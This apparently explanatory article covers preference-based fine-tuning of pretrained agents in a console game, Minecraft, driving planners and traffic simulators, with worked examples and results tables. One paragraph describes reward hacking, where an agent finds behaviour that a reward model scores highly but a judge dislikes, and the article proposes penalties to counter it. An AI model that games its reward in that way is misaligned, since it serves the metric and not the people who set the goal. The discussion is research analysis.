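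None of the scores is much below zero, so training on even a mediocre rollout pushes up the probability of its actions. Those actions become less likely overall only because better rollouts get a larger push and the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the agent goes to the left, middle and right pads in 30 per cent of runs each and fails in the other 10 per cent, and the scores are 1 for left, 0.5 for middle and right, and 0 for failure. The average score is then 0.6. In the simple policy from the previous section, with one adjustable number for each behaviour, the average push on a behaviour is its probability × (its score − 0.6), which is +0.12 for left, −0.03 each for the middle and right pads, and −0.06 for failure.

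Much of the work on learning from human preferences uses PPO (proximal policy optimization), a more complex algorithm that estimates how much each action contributed and limits the size of each update. Jelley and colleagues decided against PPO because their agent receives a reward only at the end of the rollout. They cite similar findings for language models.

Each update used 16 episodes of up to 100 steps. The full run had 600 updates, or 9,600 episodes, and took more than a day because the game runs in real time. Training changed only the last layers, which come after the transformer and turn its output into actions, so the agent processed images as before.

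When the left pad was the target, every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons, produced an agent that consistently went left, although models trained on more comparisons generally did better. The agents needed most of the 600 updates to become consistent.

To save time in the game, the team added a stage they call preference fine-tuning. They scored the rollouts already used to train the reward model, kept the top 20 per cent, and had the agent clone them before REINFORCE began. That gives 200 examples from 1,000 rollouts, but would give only about three from the 15 or so used to train the smallest reward model. The extra stage improved the later results with all the reward models. It did not make the agent reach the chosen pad consistently by itself, but after REINFORCE as well, nearly all runs ended there.

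### Why the right-hand pad was harder

Without preference fine-tuning, the agent reached the right pad in only about 40 per cent of runs after a day of training, even though that pad looks no harder to reach than the left one. Jelley and colleagues found the reason by plotting where the fine-tuned agent's successful runs started. Runs to the left pad came fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1 per cent of runs to the right pad came from the starting points on the right-hand side.

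Half of all episodes begin on that side, and in those the agent almost never earned the top reward. Reweighting alone could therefore raise the success rate to little more than 50 per cent, and the actual rate was about 40 per cent.

The ranking rule may have made things worse, because it ranks quick runs to the wrong pad above failures, and those runs were the best the agent normally produced from a right-hand starting point. Suppose 90 per cent of its runs from there end at the left or middle pad and the rest fail. If reaching a wrong pad scores 0.5 and failing scores 0, the average is 0.45, so runs to either wrong pad get a small positive advantage of 0.05. REINFORCE then trains the agent to reach the wrong pads more reliably. This is the partial-credit problem again, in a case where the agent hardly ever produces the full-credit behaviour.

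The imbalance seems to have come from the fine-tuning on chosen runs, because the pretrained agent's successful runs took more varied routes. To test this, the team skipped that stage and applied REINFORCE directly to the pretrained agent, using the same reward models. The results for the two pads were then closer, with the left slightly ahead. But the agent's success rate started lower, rose more slowly and finished lower.

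Training only on the 300 chosen runs removed most of the failures but reduced coverage. The runs provided an average of only 25 examples for each combination of starting point and pad, and the agent trained on them rarely tried some combinations at all. A further comparison also suggests this tradeoff, although its results were noisy. When the team applied REINFORCE to the agent trained only on the chosen runs, it did worse than the pretrained and fine-tuned agent at learning to go left, but better at learning to go right.

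| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Reaches a pad in 56% of runs, most often the middle one |
| Pretraining, then 300 chosen runs | Reaches a pad in 89% of runs, fairly evenly divided |
| 300 chosen runs only | Reaches a pad in about 80% of runs, the left one in under 10% |
| Pretraining, chosen runs, REINFORCE | Left pad consistently, right pad in about 40% of runs |
| The same with preference fine-tuning before REINFORCE | Either pad in nearly all runs |
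| Pretraining, then REINFORCE directly | More even between left and right, but slower and with a lower final rate |

Preference fine-tuning solved the right-pad problem within the same training budget. Jelley and colleagues explain that it makes the agent produce more of the preferred behaviour before REINFORCE starts. It is unclear how this helped from the right-hand starting points, because the cloned rollouts came from the same unbalanced agent. If a third of the 1,000 rollouts went to the right pad, only about three of those began on the right.

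The most likely explanation is generalisation. The four starting points are close together and the same network handles them all, so an agent that learns to head for the right pad from one of them will sometimes do so from another, which gives REINFORCE successes to reward. The coverage limit in the previous section treats each starting situation separately, but here it was less strict, at least between situations that look alike.

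Another approach is to prevent cloning from discarding rare choices. Standard cloning fits the recorded actions as closely as it can, even where there are few recordings. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* instead trains the policy on the posterior distribution of the demonstrator's behaviour, which is the whole range of behaviour that the recordings leave plausible. That range is wide where examples are scarce, so the policy chooses from more actions there. The paper proves that the resulting policy covers the demonstrator's actions and performs no worse than an ordinary clone before reinforcement learning. In tests on simulated and real robots, it then improved significantly more than an ordinary clone during reinforcement learning. The method should suit a case like the 300 chosen runs, but the paper did not test it on games.

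### From jumppads to a designer's wishes

A rule supplied the preferences, so the labels contained no mistakes or contradictions, and the same rule could have served directly as the reward. The experiment is therefore a sensible first test of whether the full procedure works when the answer is known, but it doesn't show that the procedure can learn a preference that nobody knows how to write as a rule. Jelley, Cao and colleagues' project page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, lists ability, gameplay style and personality as things designers might want to adjust. An agent would have to maintain a style through the changing situations of a whole match, whereas the jumppad task involves one choice and lasts about 10 seconds.

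Human judging would also take longer than the estimated hour, since subtler preferences need more comparisons. Jelley and colleagues propose showing judges several rollouts at once. By their calculation, grading five rollouts on a five-point scale yields up to ten comparisons and four times as much information per rollout watched as judging them in pairs. The labels may be noisier, because the judge has more to keep in mind.

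A subtler preference would also give the agent more opportunity for reward hacking, which means finding behaviour that the reward model scores highly but a judge would dislike. With three pads and an accurate reward model, the agent had little to exploit. If reward hacking does occur, the team recommends penalising departures from the original policy or collecting a new round of comparisons that includes the unwanted behaviour.

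The method also needs a lot of gameplay data from the game, which a studio doesn't have before release. Pretraining on other games can fill part of the gap. Magne and colleagues pretrained NitroGen without one game, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of data from that game. In a 3D action role-playing game, pretraining gave relative improvements of 52 per cent on combat and 25 per cent on navigation, but only 5 per cent on tasks specific to the game. Navigation skills such as crossing an island are the kind that carry over. The benefits were smaller in a game seen from above at a fixed angle, a type that was rarer in the pretraining data.

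In December 2025 Jelley and colleagues reissued the study as a position paper arguing that developers should train game agents the way they train language models. The paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Preferences in other game agents

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the modern method of learning from human comparisons to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others, in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games. Jelley and colleagues name two projects from 2022 and 2023 as the closest to their own, because both used human feedback to improve large imitation agents in 3D worlds. Jelley and colleagues' contribution was to apply the procedure used for language models to such an agent and examine every stage.

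More recent projects start from a pretrained agent, use human judges or select elaborate styles, but few combine these.

The closest successor is *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024), which used two pretrained Minecraft agents, GROOT and STEVE-1. Both take a goal as an extra input and represent it as a list of numbers, which has 512 entries in GROOT. The team kept the agent's weights fixed and adjusted only the goal. They started with an ordinary prompt, ran the agent a hundred times or more, and selected the best and worst rollouts. They then used the DPO loss to tune the goal. The tuned goal makes the good rollouts more likely but doesn't correspond to any particular words or video.

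Over 17 tasks, such as collecting wood or crafting a table, this improved GROOT's results by an average of 72 per cent relative to its starting level. Much of that average comes from one task, on which success rose from 1.2 to 7.4 per cent. The median improvement was 34 per cent.

Adjusting so few numbers also seems to preserve the agent's ability to cope with new surroundings. On six tasks, the team compared the method with using DPO to train the whole network, which has about 86 million parameters. Training the whole network did as well or better on four tasks in the surroundings used for training. Adjusting the goal did better on all six when the landscape, starting place or tool was different. Training only the last layers may have given some of the same protection in the jumppad study.

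The two studies disagree about whether cloning the best rollouts helps. Preference fine-tuning does this, and it helped with all the jumppad reward models. When Zhao and colleagues cloned only the good rollouts, adjusting just the goal, results fell on three of four tasks. GROOT's success rate at mining obsidian dropped from 42 to 18 per cent, while training on comparisons raised it to 57 per cent. Their explanation is that cloning good examples does not discourage common but poor ways of acting. The jumppad agent's best rollouts clearly took a different route from the rest, and reinforcement learning could then correct what cloning had missed. A successful search for obsidian may look much like an unsuccessful one for most of its length, so cloning it would copy the bad habits too.

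Rewards built into the game provided the labels for every task except climbing a hill, where people ranked the rollouts. With 40 good and 40 bad examples, GROOT's rating on TrueSkill, a system for ranking players, rose from 24.8 to 26.0. Each rating is uncertain by about 0.9, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be very confident of the order. They left out building tasks, where taste matters most, because the game has no reward for them. They also excluded tasks at which the agents always failed, because the method compares an agent's own rollouts and so needs some successes.

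Human judgement plays a larger part in *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which used feedback from 50 people on agents learning three small games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. People rated the agent's play as it happened. The method turned their ratings into comparisons and used these to train a reward model, which continued to train the agent after the person had left. The 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests gave better guidance than the group as a whole. Combining the judges' preferences by voting left more of them with a high-performing agent. But the aim was to play the games well, so the experiment provides little evidence about preferences on which capable judges would disagree.

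*Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) aims to align agents with human preferences about actions, styles and values. It starts with agents that have already learned to play well through reinforcement learning, and has to make them more like people using only a little human data, because that data is expensive to collect. An agent pretrained on human play has the opposite problem, because it has plenty of human behaviour to draw on but too much of it is unwanted.

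Agents learn the richest styles when developers write the rewards themselves. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) describes an agent for parts of Horizon Forbidden West, an open-world adventure game. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for different combat styles against 19 kinds of enemy machine, and it takes the requested style as an input. This gives a designer far more control than a choice among three pads, provided that someone can express each style as a reward.

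*Stack more levels* (2026) reverses the usual order of training in a Mario game. The agent first learns to finish levels, with extra rewards for a playstyle such as collecting items or killing enemies. It then trains on human demonstrations to make its actions look more natural. The study reports that this order makes the agent more human-like while preserving more of its playstyle. Its measure of human-likeness counts exact matches with the actions in 95 recorded human runs, so an action that another person might well have taken can lower the score.

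## Making a driving planner more aggressive with styled demonstrations

A program could check which jumppad an agent had reached in the console game, but there is no such test for aggressive driving, because the same speed can be bold on one street and ordinary on the next. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded drives as the standard. Its method, TrajHF, takes a planner pretrained on ordinary driving and trains it to plan paths closer to those of drivers in clips labelled aggressive. The paper, by a team from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and Tsinghua University, was first published as *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and it represents recorded driving as a weighted sum of styles.

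"Aggressive" is a mild word here. Overtaking a cyclist counts as aggressive, and staying behind one counts as conservative.

### Takeovers as a guide to style

Most driving reveals little about style, since cautious and impatient people drive much the same way on an empty road. Li and colleagues use the term "preference scenarios" for situations that do reveal style, such as coming up behind a slow vehicle that the driver can pass only by using the opposite lane. The team first had people search the recordings for these scenarios, but this took too long.

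They then looked at takeovers, when a driver takes control from the automated system. They sorted these into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and kept only those related to style. For example, when a driver takes over because the car is too slow behind a cyclist, the takeover identifies a scene where people could reasonably act in two ways and shows which one the driver prefers. The team could use these cases to write rules or train models that find similar scenes in a much larger set of driving data.

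Labels also have to be placed at the right moment in a clip. If a label falls too early, the driver hasn't yet done anything aggressive, and if it falls too late, the manoeuvre is already under way. The team therefore labelled key frames, where the car's speed or direction changes noticeably, and defined these frames precisely enough for a program to find them. People checked a random sample and could revise the definitions.

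This produced 4,489 clips with 78,041 frames of aggressive driving. The team used 3,835 of the clips for training and kept 317 for testing. The planner had learned from six million frames of ordinary driving, so the styled training set was about 1 per cent as large.

### Eight paths and a reward

The planner takes front camera images and laser distance measurements and returns a path of eight points covering the next four seconds. It is a diffusion model that turns noise into a path in ten steps. At each step, the network computes the mean of a normal distribution, and the program samples the next, less noisy version of the path from it. Because the program can calculate the probability of each sample, reinforcement learning can treat the ten steps as ten actions.

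For each training scene, the planner samples eight paths. A path earns more reward the closer it lies to the one the aggressive driver took, with equal weight on the average distance along the path and the distance at its last point. GRPO, the algorithm that compares rollouts within a small group, then gives path k the advantage

A_k = (r_k − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

where r_k is its reward and std is the standard deviation. In its simplest form, the loss is the sum over the eight paths of

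−A_k Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | ψₜ)

where aₜ is the draw at denoising step t and ψₜ is the information the planner had at that step. All ten draws behind a path share that path's advantage.

Suppose the car is 10 metres behind a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, and the recorded driver moved out by 3 metres in the first second and passed at 10 metres per second. If the reward is minus the mean of the two distances in metres, a path that follows the cyclist gets a reward of about −16, and one that moves out the same way as the driver but passes at 8 metres per second gets about −6. If six of the eight paths follow and two pass, the average reward is −13.5 and the standard deviation is 4.3. Each passing path then has an advantage of +1.7, and each following path has −0.6.

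GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each path's reward, so it directly makes below-average paths less likely, whereas the jumppad agent's REINFORCE updates made even mediocre runs slightly more likely. GRPO calculates the average from the group, so it doesn't need the second network that PPO would train to estimate it.

Unlike a yes-or-no reward, a distance reward still gives a training signal when no path in the group shows the wanted behaviour. If all eight paths follow the cyclist, the one that edges out furthest or keeps the highest speed scores best, so the update moves the planner towards that path. The drawback is that the reward also gives partial credit for following the cyclist faster.

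Once all eight paths overtake, they may differ by only a few centimetres, but dividing by the standard deviation still scales those differences up to the usual size. The update therefore keeps favouring the path nearest to the recording, even when the others are just as aggressive.

To hold the planner near its starting point, Li and colleagues added a cloning term. A frozen copy of the pretrained planner, π_ref, generates denoising sequences, and the tuned planner has to keep them probable:

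L = L_RL + α L_BC, where L_BC = −E_{π_ref}[Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | ψₜ)]

Apart from a constant, L_BC is KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) measured over the denoising steps. This direction of the KL divergence penalises the loss of rare manoeuvres. How strongly it protects them depends on the weight α, which is only 0.001 in the team's main experiments.

### What changed on the road scenes

The comparison method was supervised fine-tuning of the same planner on the same aggressive clips, using the planner's original loss. The errors below are displacement errors in metres. Average error is the mean over all the planner's samples, and closest-sample error (minADE) counts only the sample nearest to the recorded path. The diversity score measures how little the sampled paths overlap.

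| | Pretrained | Supervised fine-tuning | TrajHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive scenes: average error | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Aggressive scenes: closest-sample error | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Aggressive scenes: diversity | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Judged at least as good as pretrained | – | 65% | 75% |
| Ordinary scenes: average error | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary scenes: closest-sample error | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
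| Ordinary scenes: diversity | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Both kinds of training brought the planner closer to the aggressive drivers, and on average TrajHF brought it closer than the other did. In one scene that Li and colleagues illustrate, the pretrained planner stayed behind cyclists or pedestrians near a parked vehicle while another vehicle approached from ahead. After tuning, it planned to pass them in the opposite lane. In another scene, it already planned to pass before tuning, but too slowly, and tuning raised its speed.

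The team also had people judge the paths, because a path can lie far from the recorded one and still overtake. They picked 199 test clips in which the pretrained planner had clearly missed the expected style. For each clip, five professional annotators who regularly label driving styles compared two paths without knowing which planner had produced them. They chose the path that better fitted the requested style or called it a tie.

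The figures of 75 and 65 per cent count ties as successes, so they can't show on their own how often tuning helped. An unchanged copy of the pretrained planner would tie every time and score 100 per cent. The annotators preferred the pretrained path to TrajHF's in about a quarter of the scenes, and to the supervised fine-tuning path in about a third, even though the team had selected scenes where the pretrained planner did badly. TrajHF is probably the more aggressive of the two tuned planners, since its paths also lie closer to the aggressive recordings, but the annotators never compared the two directly. They also judged only how well each path matched the style, not whether a passenger would like it.

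### A lower average from a narrower range

Although TrajHF was trained only on aggressive clips, its average error on ordinary scenes fell by 13 per cent, while its closest-sample error rose by more than half. Li and colleagues take the lower average as a sign that reinforcement learning preserves general driving ability better than supervised fine-tuning does.

A planner can lower its average error by producing less varied paths. Suppose that in a scene 70 per cent of drivers wait and 30 per cent pass, and the two paths are a distance D apart. A planner that samples the paths in those proportions has an average error of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × D, or 0.42D. Eight samples almost always include the path the driver took, so its closest-sample error is only about 0.02D. A planner that always waits has an error of 0.3D on both measures. Its average error is lower, but it never passes, as 30 per cent of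 drivers do.

TrajHF's results show the same pattern, and its diversity fell on both sets of scenes. The drop in average error on ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence that the planner drives better there. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is more informative, because that method did worse on both measures in ordinary scenes. Its samples spread out, presumably because the planner had to cover the new aggressive paths while keeping many of its old ones, but they came no closer to what ordinary drivers did.

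Lower diversity doesn't always make a planner worse. When Li and colleagues enlarged the pretraining set from 810,000 to six million frames, the diversity score on ordinary scenes fell from 0.28 to 0.26, but the closest-sample error also fell, from 0.40 to 0.37. The lost diversity was probably scatter around sensible paths. But after TrajHF the closest-sample error rose, which suggests the planner had lost some useful alternatives.

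The weight on the cloning term controls how much it gives up. The team trained the planner at five values of α and tested each version on the aggressive scenes:

| Cloning weight α | Average error | Closest-sample error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.360 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 0.75 | 0.360 |
| 0.01 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.255 |
| 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.255 |
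| 0 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.249 |

At α = 0.1, the planner achieved 85 per cent of the improvement in average error that it achieved at 0.001, with no loss of diversity and a slightly better closest-sample error. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered average error by another 5 or 6 centimetres but reduced diversity by 29 per cent, and reducing it further brought no gain. On these measures, 0.1 or 0.01 looks like a better choice than the 0.001 used for the headline results. Training at 0.001 may have made the paths look more aggressive in ways that distance doesn't capture, but the annotators judged only the planner trained at that value.

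This is encouraging for anyone who wants to select a style without losing the alternatives. A planner with several aggressive options can still overtake late when an early overtake is blocked, so it is more adaptable than one that has learned a single path in each scene.

### What the reward leaves out

TrajHF based its reward on the distance to drives that people had helped to identify as aggressive. Although the paper's title mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, TrajHF did not train a reward model on human comparisons and used them only for the final test.

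Li and colleagues explain that they used annotators in the evaluation because distance is a poor measure of style. A path may be faster, slower or further to one side than the recorded one, whether or not the car overtakes. But the same objection applies to the reward they trained on.

In the cyclist example, the reward scores a collision above a proper overtake. A car that moves out properly and passes at 8 metres per second earns −6. One that stays in its lane and drives straight on at 9 metres per second hits the cyclist within 2.5 seconds, but earns about −4 because it stays nearer to the recorded overtake for most of the four seconds. If both paths appeared in a group of eight, GRPO would reinforce the collision more strongly. This flaw may rarely matter, because a planner cloned from human driving will seldom propose such a path and the cloning term discourages it from starting to.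 But safety then depends on what the planner learned in pretraining, since a reward based on distance alone doesn't account for the cyclist.

A learned reward model could in principle recognise an overtake at any speed, but its errors would be harder to foresee, and it would need many comparisons by people who agree on what "aggressive" means. The team says human labels for style are subjective, inconsistent and expensive.

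### A safety score for a different planner

TrajHF also scored 94.0 out of 100 on NavSim, a benchmark that checks plans against recorded traffic. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), a plan scores zero if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (weight 5) and comfort (weight 2).

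That result doesn't show that the aggressive planner is safe, because it came from a different planner from the one tuned on Li Auto's aggressive clips. For a fair comparison with other teams, Li and colleagues entered a planner pretrained without Li Auto's data. It also generated 100 candidate paths for each scene and rejected all but one, so the score depends on the filter as well as the paths. *Driving on Registers* lists a version of TrajHF, labelled "EM", at only 87.6, and the filtering may explain much of the difference.

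Even a high score would not have shown that the tuned planner overtakes safely. NavSim is non-reactive, so other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. The safety of overtaking in the opposite lane depends largely on how the oncoming driver reacts, and a recording made when no one was overtaking does not contain that reaction.

*Driving on Registers* also shows a change in a planner's style without aggressive demonstrations. Its planner proposes several paths, predicts a score for each safety and comfort criterion, and picks the path with the best weighted total. In one scene, the planner with the standard weights travelled faster, and its paths were less spread out, than with a different set of weights. The reweighted planner made shorter, more passive plans and coped better with the unfamiliar scenes in a harder version of the benchmark. A developer can adjust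 such weights in minutes, but this only produces the desired style if the score already includes the quantities that define it.

### When a correction comes too late to copy

TrajHF used takeovers to find scenes and names automatic labelling from takeovers as future work. This is attractive because cars already on the road produce takeovers every day and nobody has to annotate them. But *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows why the recorded corrections make poor training examples in their raw form.

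They collected recordings of takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, including the 30 seconds before and after each takeover. Navigation, lane changes and obstacle avoidance accounted for more than 90 per cent of the problems. After removing faulty recordings, they had 11,162 segments, or about four million frames.

Ten times a second, the planner produces 32 possible paths for the next six seconds and picks one. If a person takes control two seconds from now, the recorded path for the next six seconds contains two seconds of the driving they objected to, followed by four seconds of correction. A planner that clones this path learns to make the mistake and then correct it. Some takeovers are unnecessary, and cloning those teaches the planner to abandon a sound plan.

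Ren and colleagues repair the timing by moving the correction forward. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds from now, the path shifted by Δ seconds consists of the points

p(0.1k + Δ) − p(Δ), for k = 1, …, 60

This takes the six seconds of driving that begin Δ seconds from now and slides them back to the car's current position. The team made five versions of each path, with shifts from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. In the example, the two-second shift starts the correction immediately. They discarded a shifted path if its initial speed differed from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees.

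Shifting works well for braking or changing lanes early, but it can take the path out of the drivable area. This happened to some of the shifted paths in two of the four scenes the team illustrates, a night-time right turn and a curving ramp. The team therefore added the planner's own 32 paths and three randomly stretched or shrunken copies of each. Together with the five shifted paths and the original recording, this gave 134 candidates.

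A separate network, the scorer, learned to rank the candidates from two losses. The first trains it to give the highest score to the candidate closest to what was actually driven. This loss has full weight in normal driving and after a takeover, when a person is at the wheel, but only a tenth of that weight in the six seconds before a takeover. The second applies only to those six seconds:

L = log(1 + exp(s_rec − s̃))

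Here s_rec is the score of the recorded path, and s̃ is the logarithm of the average of exp(s) over the alternatives. The loss is 0.69 when the two are equal and 0.05 when s_rec is 3 points lower, so training pushes the recorded path's score below that of the alternatives as a group. The loss doesn't assume that any particular alternative is good, which matters because nobody drove the alternatives and their outcomes are unknown. The scorer has to rank them mainly by what it learned from uninterrupted driving.

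The team used the trained scorer to replace the recorded path with the best candidate, but only in the last six seconds before a takeover and only if the candidate scored more than 0.1 higher. This changed 34 per cent of the targets in those six seconds. They then fine-tuned only the parts of the planner that produce and select paths. For each target they adjusted only the nearest of the 32 paths, which should leave the others mostly intact, although they report no diversity score to confirm this.

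They tested the planner in closed loop on 587 scenes reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. The table gives the percentage of scenes that each version passed:

| Scene | Original planner | Cloning the recordings | Repaired targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 86.9 | 84.9 | 92.7 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.4 | 78.9 | 82.5 |
| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 40.8 | 38.8 | 51.0 |
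| Junction | 67.7 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.6 | 63.8 | 72.3 |
| All scenes | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

Cloning the late corrections still helped overall, but it made the planner slightly worse at handling cars that cut in and at passing obstacles. The repaired targets improved every category. In one scene where a pedestrian steps into the car's path, the original planner braked at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the improved one braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and nearly stopped. The evidence is thin for passing obstacles, the manoeuvre most like TrajHF's overtakes, because successes rose only from 20 to 25 in 49 scenes.

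The size of the shift seems to matter a good deal. With shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, the success rate was 75.9 per cent, hardly better than cloning. Adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.5 per cent. Unless this gain is chance variation between training runs, many of the corrections came about two seconds late. When the team dropped the six-second window and the 0.1 margin, the scorer replaced more of the targets (78 per cent), and the success rate fell by 2 points.

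Using the scorer directly as a reward also worked less well, with a success rate of 77.3 per cent. Ren and colleagues suggest that the planner's paths drifted away from those the scorer was trained on, which made its scores unreliable. Fixing the targets in advance avoids this, because the scorer never has to rate the changing planner's paths.

In these tests, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, as in NavSim, and the checks the team describes cover collisions and valid output. The results therefore measure safety and provide little evidence of whether drivers would find the car too timid or too pushy. The training data can't separate these two complaints either. Whether a driver takes over to avoid a crash or because the car won't pass a cyclist, the takeover lowers the score of whatever the car did just before. In a large fleet, this would move the planner towards the preferences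 of the drivers who intervene most often, unless someone first sorts the takeovers by reason, as TrajHF's developers did.

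## Using driving logs and safety rules to rank a model's own behaviour

TrajHF needed people to help find and label aggressive driving. Developers who only want safer or more realistic driving can often avoid this work by having the pretrained model produce many rollouts of the same scene, then ranking them using a recording of what really happened or a set of safety rules.

Much of this research concerns traffic simulators, in which a model controls the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around the car under test. These road users have to react as people would, which replayed recordings can't do.

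### How Waymo scores simulated traffic

In Waymo's *Sim Agents* benchmark, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Its score depends on how probable the real continuation is, judging by those versions. For each road user, the scoring program puts the speeds from all the versions in a histogram. If 30 per cent of them fall in the same bin as the recorded speed at some moment, that moment scores 0.3. The program does the same for other features, such as acceleration and distance to the road edge, and combines the results into one realism score.

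*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the weights in the 2025 version of Waymo's scoring formula. Collisions and leaving the road count for 25 per cent each, and eight other features share the remaining half. Waymo revises the formula every year, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

### Comparing 64 versions of one scene

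Tian and Goel used recordings to improve a small traffic model with one million parameters, with a method they call DPA-OMF. For each training scene, they sampled 64 rollouts and ranked them by similarity to the recording. They paired the 16 most similar rollouts with the 16 least similar, which gave 16 comparisons per scene, and trained the model on these with a loss closely related to DPO's.

They also measured how long people would need to do the ranking. Five participants compared 500 pairs of simulations, taking an average of 0.7 seconds for scenes with one road user and 42 seconds for scenes with 80. At that rate, one person would need about 633 days to label the comparisons in the experiment.

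The ranking uses five features of each road user at each moment: whether it is in a collision, its distance from the road edge, its clearance from others, its control effort (roughly, how hard it accelerates or brakes) and its speed. Their weights are 10, 5, 2, 1 and 1. The distance between a rollout and the recording comes from optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one collection of values into another:

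d = min over μ of Σₜ Σᵤ μₜᵤ c(xₜ, yᵤ)

Here xₜ holds the features at moment t of the rollout, yᵤ holds those at moment u of the recording, and c is the difference between them. μₜᵤ is how much of moment t the method matches with moment u. Every moment carries the same total weight, and the method sums the distances for all the road users in the scene.

Suppose a recorded driver slows for one second to let another car merge, with speeds of 10, 4, 10 and 10 metres per second. In rollout A the car slows one second later, so its speeds are 10, 10, 4 and 10. In rollout B it drives at a steady 8 and never makes room. Comparing the speeds second by second gives an average difference of 3 for A and 2.5 for B, so B looks more human. Optimal transport can match A's moment at 4 metres per second with the recorded driver's, which gives A a distance of 0 and leaves B at 2.5.

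The drawback of this tolerance is that slowing a second late can also mean hitting the merging car. The speeds alone would not show a collision, so the ranking relies on the heavily weighted collision feature to detect it.

Tian and Goel checked the optimal-transport distance before training on it. They sampled 128 rollouts per scene, ranked them by this distance and by displacement error, and computed the realism score for groups of 32 at successive positions in each ranking. Lower displacement error went with a higher score at first, but once the rollouts were reasonably realistic, being closer to the recorded paths hardly raised their score. The optimal-transport distance continued to predict the score further up the ranking.

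The training results show the same difference:

| Training | Realism | Map compliance | Closest-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.721 | 0.815 | 1.40 m |
| Comparisons ranked by optimal transport (DPA-OMF) | 0.739 | 0.867 | 1.41 m |
| Comparisons ranked by displacement error | 0.714 | 0.812 | 1.38 m |
| Cloning the 32 best by optimal transport | 0.723 | 0.826 | 1.43 m |
| Cloning the 32 best by displacement error | 0.715 | 0.816 | 1.39 m |

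Most of the gain from DPA-OMF came from map compliance, which mainly measures whether road users stay on the road. Ranking by displacement error brought the closest sample slightly nearer to the recording but made the traffic less realistic. Cloning the best rollouts achieved little because it also made the worst ones more likely.

The gain may overstate the improvement in driving, because the five features used for ranking also go into the benchmark's realism score. The ranking and the score are calculated differently, but training still favoured qualities that the benchmark measures.

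Whether ranking improves realism depends on the features used. Ranking by collisions alone still raised realism slightly, to 0.724. Ranking by progress alone lowered it to 0.710, and ranking by comfort alone lowered it to 0.705. Tian and Goel attribute the decline to more collisions. A smooth rollout ranks highly for comfort even if it ends in a collision.

A simpler way to build comparisons is to prefer the recorded driving to every rollout. With the same number of comparisons, this method left realism at 0.720. After pretraining, the model already assigned much higher probability to the recordings than to its rollouts, and the new training mostly increased that difference without teaching the model which of its own rollouts were better.

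Tian and Goel also trained a classifier to tell recordings from rollouts. It learned to rely on smoothness, because recorded paths are smooth and the model's paths often zigzag. It gave a human-like but zigzagging simulation a 19 per cent chance of being preferred, and gave a smooth simulation in which cars got stuck an 88 per cent chance. Comparing rollouts only with each other avoids this problem, because they all come from the same model.

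Realism fell when there were too few comparisons, for example an average of one for every two scenes. Tian and Goel call this over-optimisation. A small set of comparisons describes good driving incompletely, and the model learns chance features of the set along with the preference. With more comparisons, the same KL divergence from the pretrained model brought a larger gain, but realism still eventually fell if training moved the model too far.

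### Practice with the model's own mistakes

An earlier Waymo project used reinforcement learning instead of fixed comparisons. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, gave each road user i a reward at every step t:

rₜ,ᵢ = −(distance from its recorded position) − λ × (1 if it is in a collision, otherwise 0)

They trained the model with REINFORCE, the algorithm used for the jumppad agent. The jumppad agent received one score for a whole rollout, but here each action is credited only with the rewards that follow it, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step. An action that starts a drift towards the kerb therefore receives much of the penalty for the distance that builds up afterwards. The model predicts every road user's movements, so it can serve as its own simulator.

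The table shows the results for the version with one million parameters. A higher collision score is better, and replaying the recording scores 1.

| Training | Collision score | Realism | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.544 | 0.490 | 6.3 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0 | 0.834 | 0.590 | 2.4 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 2 | 0.863 | 0.597 | 2.4 m |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 5 | 0.844 | 0.595 | 2.8 m |
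| Fine-tuned, λ = 10 | 0.831 | 0.594 | 3.1 m |
| Reward alone, no pretraining | 0.239 | 0.320 | 7.8 m |

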